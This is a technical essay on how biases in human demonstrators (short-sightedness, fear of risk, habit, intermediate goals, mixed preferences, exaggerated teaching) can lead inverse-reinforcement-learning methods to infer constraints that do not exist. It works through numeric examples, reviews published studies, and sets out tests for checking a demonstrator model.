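Suppose the route through X starts with a steep step that takes 3 units of effort, followed by a step that takes 1, and the only alternative is eight steps that take 1 each. A demonstrator who considers only the next step compares 3 with 1, and at β = 1 takes the long route 88 percent of the time even when X is allowed. An observer who assumes the demonstrator plans the whole route compares 4 with 8 and treats each long walk as 55.6-to-1 evidence for a ban on X, when the correct factor for this demonstrator is 1.14.

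If the person started just beyond the steep step, they would go through X, which would reveal the error. Another sign of the error is that the person also avoids steep first steps on tasks with no constraints. The remedy is to calculate action values over a limited number of steps and to estimate that number on tasks whose rules are known.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated short-sightedness and other biases to see how they affect reward inference. They started from the Bellman update, the step that planning algorithms repeat to compute the value of each state. The update adds the immediate reward of each action to the expected value of the next state, then takes the maximum over actions. They produced each bias by changing one part of this calculation.

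| Part of the update | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann model |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control |
| Size of rewards | Loss aversion and reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Weight on later rewards | A planning cut-off, steep discounting, hyperbolic discounting |

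Chan and colleagues ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. They scored each observer by the log probability it gave the true reward. Observers that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 scored much worse than observers that used the correct bias. In some cases, keeping the prior and ignoring the demonstrations would have scored better.

In one of their grid examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the person's planning horizon. From this walk, a Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward is nearly as large as the distant one, or larger. If both rewards were known and the model were used to infer constraints, the same walk would suggest that something blocks the way to the larger reward.

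The observer's model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still got better results than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a planning cut-off and steep discounting.

A demonstrator's bias can help an observer infer the reward if the observer knows about the bias. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which correctly modelled behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, an observer could learn at most 1.39 nats (the natural log of 4). A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 nats, and one who planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.004. The seven-step driver merged between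 two cars whatever the reward, while the three-step driver went off the road to overtake if the reward gave enough weight to speed.

These results concern rewards and simulated people, but the mechanism should also apply to constraints. Suppose a side street looks quick at first but leads to a long detour. A good planner avoids it whether or not it is forbidden. Someone known to look only one step ahead would enter it half the time if it were open. If this person never enters it on ten independent walks, the odds that it is forbidden rise by a factor of 1,024.

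### Fear of risk

A cautious person can make a risky place look forbidden. Suppose crossing an icy bridge has a reward of −2, with a 5 percent chance of a fall that adds −20, and a safe detour has a reward of −4. Crossing has the better average reward, −3 against −4. At β = 1, the observer expects 73 percent of demonstrators to cross if there is no ban, so each detour counts as 3.7-to-1 evidence for a ban, and ten detours count as about 500,000 to 1.

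In Chan and colleagues' pessimism model, the demonstrator multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ωv), where v is the outcome's value and ω is negative, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With ω = −0.2, the demonstrator treats a 5 percent chance of falling as 74 percent. This demonstrator almost never crosses the bridge, so a detour provides almost no evidence of a ban. Maximum causal entropy fixes the gamble example, but it doesn't fix this one because it assumes that people care only about expected reward. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of human experts may need to include attitudes to risk.

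If the person crosses the same bridge when it is dry, the ice was probably the reason for the detours. The observer can therefore collect demonstrations with the risk removed, or estimate ω on tasks where nothing is forbidden and the risks vary.

### Habit and repeated walks

Multiplying the probabilities of ten walks treats them as ten separate decisions. But someone who chose a route on Monday may just repeat it for the rest of the week. Suppose that on each walk after the first, a person repeats the previous route with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses afresh. The Bayes factor for a ban on X from N middle-route walks is then

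8.26 × [(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.982) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.119)]^(N − 1).

For ten walks this is about 19, compared with 1.5 billion if the choices were independent. If X is open, about one in 19 people with this habit would miss it on all ten walks. Anyone who collects ten walks from each of several dozen people should expect a few of them to do this.

Habit also affects choices that make no difference to the reward. If there are two equally good ways around a pillar and each person always uses the same one, that person's walks are not independent. Another sign of habit is that one person's walks resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. But people can also be consistent because of a goal or a belief about the map, so consistency alone doesn't identify habit.

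One walk from each of ten people is usually more informative than ten walks from one person, who may repeat earlier choices. If only one person is available, the observer can change the start and the destination to force new choices. If the data have already been collected, the observer can add the probability of repetition to the model and estimate it from tasks without constraints.

### Goals that change partway

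Someone who stops at a shop and then walks home has two goals in sequence. If the observer knows only about the second, the detour to the shop looks like a way around something forbidden. A path that is inefficient overall but efficient both to the shop and from the shop to home suggests an intermediate goal, as does a pause at the same place on every trip.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split a single demonstration into segments, each with its own subgoal and constraints. They use a Dirichlet process prior, which puts no upper limit on the number of segments. Under this prior, each observed action joins an existing segment with probability proportional to the number of actions already there, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant η. A larger η therefore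 gives more segments.

Within a segment, the likelihood is the Boltzmann choice probability based on optimal action values. A constraint keeps some feature, such as distance from a wall, close to its average in that segment. The method samples the segments in turn, along with their subgoals and constraints. To limit the search, it constrains either all the features that stayed steady in a segment or none.

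In one test, a simulated robot arm had to slide a clamp along a pipe after a single demonstration on a straight pipe. The researchers tried 100 starting positions for each pipe, with two settings of η.

| Method | Pipe with a 180° bend | Pipe with several bends |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals and constraints | 97 and 98 | 95 and 98 |
| Subgoals alone | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Maximum-entropy reward | 39 | 0 |

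The learned constraints were clearly useful, but the test doesn't show that each one was real. With only one demonstration, any feature the person happened to hold steady can become part of a constraint. Testing on new pipes would not reveal an unnecessary restriction unless it interfered with the task.

Allowing subgoals also weakens the evidence for a ban. In the three-route example, an errand on the middle route explains the walk as well as a ban on X does. If the prior probability that the demonstrator has a regular errand there is 0.1, that person's walks can never favour a ban by more than 10 to 1. Asking about errands, or recording the person on a day without one, could show which explanation is right.

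### Groups with different aims

When demonstrators have different tastes, one average reward can predict behaviour that none of them would show. Suppose half the walkers value a grassy route at 4, a rocky one at 0 and a mixed one at 2, and the other half swap the values for grass and rock. Each route is worth 2 on average, so at β = 1 an observer who uses the average expects a third of walkers to take the mixed route, but only 12 percent of either group would. If 20 walkers all avoid it, the average model gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 for a ban on the mixed route, while a model with two groups gives 12 to 1.

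A sign of this problem is that the observed routes form clusters while the model predicts many routes in between. The remedy is a mixture likelihood like the one Shah and colleagues use. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type of demonstrator, uses these probabilities as weights to update each type's reward, and then searches for constraints that all the types share.

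On a 5-by-5 grid, they report a mean squared error of 0.027 in the inferred constraints, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. The separate types probably contribute little to this improvement, since the single-type version of their algorithm did almost as well. More of it may come from learning rewards that the older methods take as given.

The modeller must set the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues propose replacing this choice with a Dirichlet process, the prior that Park and colleagues use for subgoals. The method also assumes that every type faces the same hard constraints. If a road is closed to lorries but open to cars, a single recorded car on that road leads the method to rule out the ban for lorries too. Recording who each demonstrator was, and which rules might apply to them, avoids this error.

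### When a demonstration is a lesson

People who know that a robot is learning from them may exaggerate, for example by avoiding the cells on either side of a forbidden cell as well as the cell itself. Suppose half of all ordinary walkers would cross one of those neighbouring cells. After ten demonstrations that avoid it, an observer who treats them as ordinary walking will multiply the odds that this allowed cell is forbidden by 1,024. The observer can detect the exaggeration by asking some people to teach the task and others simply to do it, then comparing how far each group stays from the forbidden cell.

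A teacher can also choose a route because it is informative. In the three-route example, suppose only X is forbidden and the teacher wants the observer, who assumes ordinary walking, to infer this. After seeing the middle route, the observer would give the right answer a probability of 0.44. After seeing the long route, the observer would give it 0.89, because that route also shows that Y is open. A determined teacher therefore takes the long route, even though it has eight steps.

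If the observer knows this is a lesson, the middle route is also evidence about Y. A teacher would have shown that Y was open if they could, so Y must be forbidden as well as X. But if the person was just walking home, that conclusion is unjustified, and the probability of a ban on Y should be 0.504. The observer needs to know what instructions the demonstrator received, so the data set should include them.

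### What theory says about small errors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the demonstrator model still let an observer with unlimited data infer a good reward. With a Boltzmann model, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must also rank all other policies correctly, only β can be wrong. A model that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal tolerates no error.

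None of the standard models is guaranteed to give the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount factor. The transition probabilities describe the map, and the discount factor describes how much the demonstrator cares about the future, so ignorance of the map and short-sightedness are both serious errors under this analysis. The results may not hold if the observer already knows a lot about the reward, and in constraint inference the observer knows the nominal reward.

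Fixing the reward to its known value also prevents its scale from absorbing the error from a wrong β, as it mostly would if the reward were unknown. The error then has to affect something else, and it can produce a false ban.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who differs very little from the assumed model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

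Their second result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model, so improving the model lowers the bound on the error. Their experiments with simulated biases and human demonstrations agreed with this more encouraging result, but they also found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

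Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the error measure used in this result. Two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and still rank every policy in opposite orders. For example, a reward of 0.001 for reaching a goal is close to −0.001, but an agent would seek the goal under one and avoid it under the other. They instead use a distance based on how rewards rank policies, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also call the concavity condition opaque and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically holds.

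Neither side's theorems cover constraints. A slightly wrong model can't move the odds of a ban very far when there are few demonstrations. But a small error per walk can still produce near-certainty over many demonstrations, as in the example of the cell that the model expects 1 percent of people to cross.

One reply is that fitting β partly corrects for many biases. Suppose the observer first watches the person who doesn't know the short route walk across the same map, with X and Y known to be open. The person takes the middle route every time, so the best-fitting β is 0.12. With this β, ten more walks favour a ban on X by about 330 to 1, which is still wrong but much less extreme than 1.5 billion to 1. However, a demonstrator with β = 0.12 should often take the long route, and this person never does. If the observer comes to believe that X is forbidden, the same ten walks therefore favour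 a false ban on Y by about 120 to 1. β can represent how often a person misses the best route, but not that they make the same mistake every time.

### Testing the model before using it

The first test is to recover known constraints from simulated demonstrators. McPherson and colleagues, like Scobee and Sastry before them, did this with agents that followed the assumed choice model. Such a test catches programming errors and shows how much data the method needs. If the modeller draws the true constraints from the prior many times, about 90 percent of the cells with a posterior probability near 0.9 should be forbidden.

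The modeller should then repeat the simulation with demonstrators who violate the model. These demonstrators might lack part of the map, plan only a few steps ahead, fear risk, repeat old routes or occasionally break a constraint. The results show which departures cause false bans and how quickly. They can't show which biases the real demonstrators have, and the simulation will omit any bias the modeller didn't think of.

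The next test is to predict demonstrations that the observer didn't use for inference. These should come from different people or different tasks, because if the same person's walks are in both sets, habit alone can make the predictions look good. Even with new people, this test can favor a false constraint. If nobody knows the short route, the model that forbids X gives each new middle-route walk a probability of 0.98, while the true hypothesis gives it 0.12. A task that starts on the far side of X, where people know the way through, would be more likely to expose the mistake.

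The third test compares the route frequencies in the data with those in data sets simulated from the fitted model. If X is forbidden and β is 1, four or more long routes in ten walks should occur in about one in 50,000 data sets, so seeing them would clearly signal a problem. The order of the walks matters too. Someone who takes one route five times and then the other five times has switched once. If each walk were an independent choice between two equally likely routes, ten walks would contain at most one switch only 2 percent of the time.

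Matching frequencies don't prove that the explanation is right. On the original map, a person who doesn't know the short route and a person who obeys a ban on X produce the same frequencies, so comparing those frequencies can't distinguish them.

The fourth test is to run the whole method on a task known to have no constraints, so that any constraint it infers is false. Chan and colleagues note that reward inference is hard to check on real people because researchers can't directly observe a person's reward. Constraints are easier to check because an experimenter can set up a room where nothing is forbidden.

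If nothing is forbidden and the demonstrator model is correct, the average Bayes factor in favour of any particular ban is 1. In the three-route example, one walk gives a factor of 8.26 with probability 0.121 and a factor of 0 otherwise. Because the average is 1, a factor of k or more has a probability of at most 1/k. A single factor of a million on an unconstrained task is therefore strong evidence against the demonstrator model.

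This test can miss a bias if the unconstrained task is easier or more familiar than the real one. For example, people may know every path in the test room but not the building where the robot will work. The test can also miss a bias if it includes too few tasks. If 20 independent tasks produce no false bans, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is still 14 percent. Teachers exaggerate only when there is a rule to teach, so the experimenter should also include a task with one known constraint and look for false bans around its edges.

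If these tests show that demonstrations depend on each other, and the modeller can't describe how, the last step is to down-weight the likelihood by raising it to a power w between 0 and 1. For the person who repeats the previous route with probability 0.9, w = 0.14 reduces the factor from ten middle-route walks from 1.5 billion to the correct value of about 19. For 100 walks by the same person, the right w is about 0.05. A simpler and usually cautious choice is to set w to 1 divided by the person's number of walks, so that each person counts as one demonstration.

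Down-weighting doesn't soften a hard constraint, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It also doesn't correct a mistaken explanation of the behaviour. With w = 0.05, 100 walks by someone who doesn't know the short route still favour the false ban by tens of thousands to 1. To lower those odds, the observer has to include some prior probability that the person doesn't know the route, or find out whether they do.
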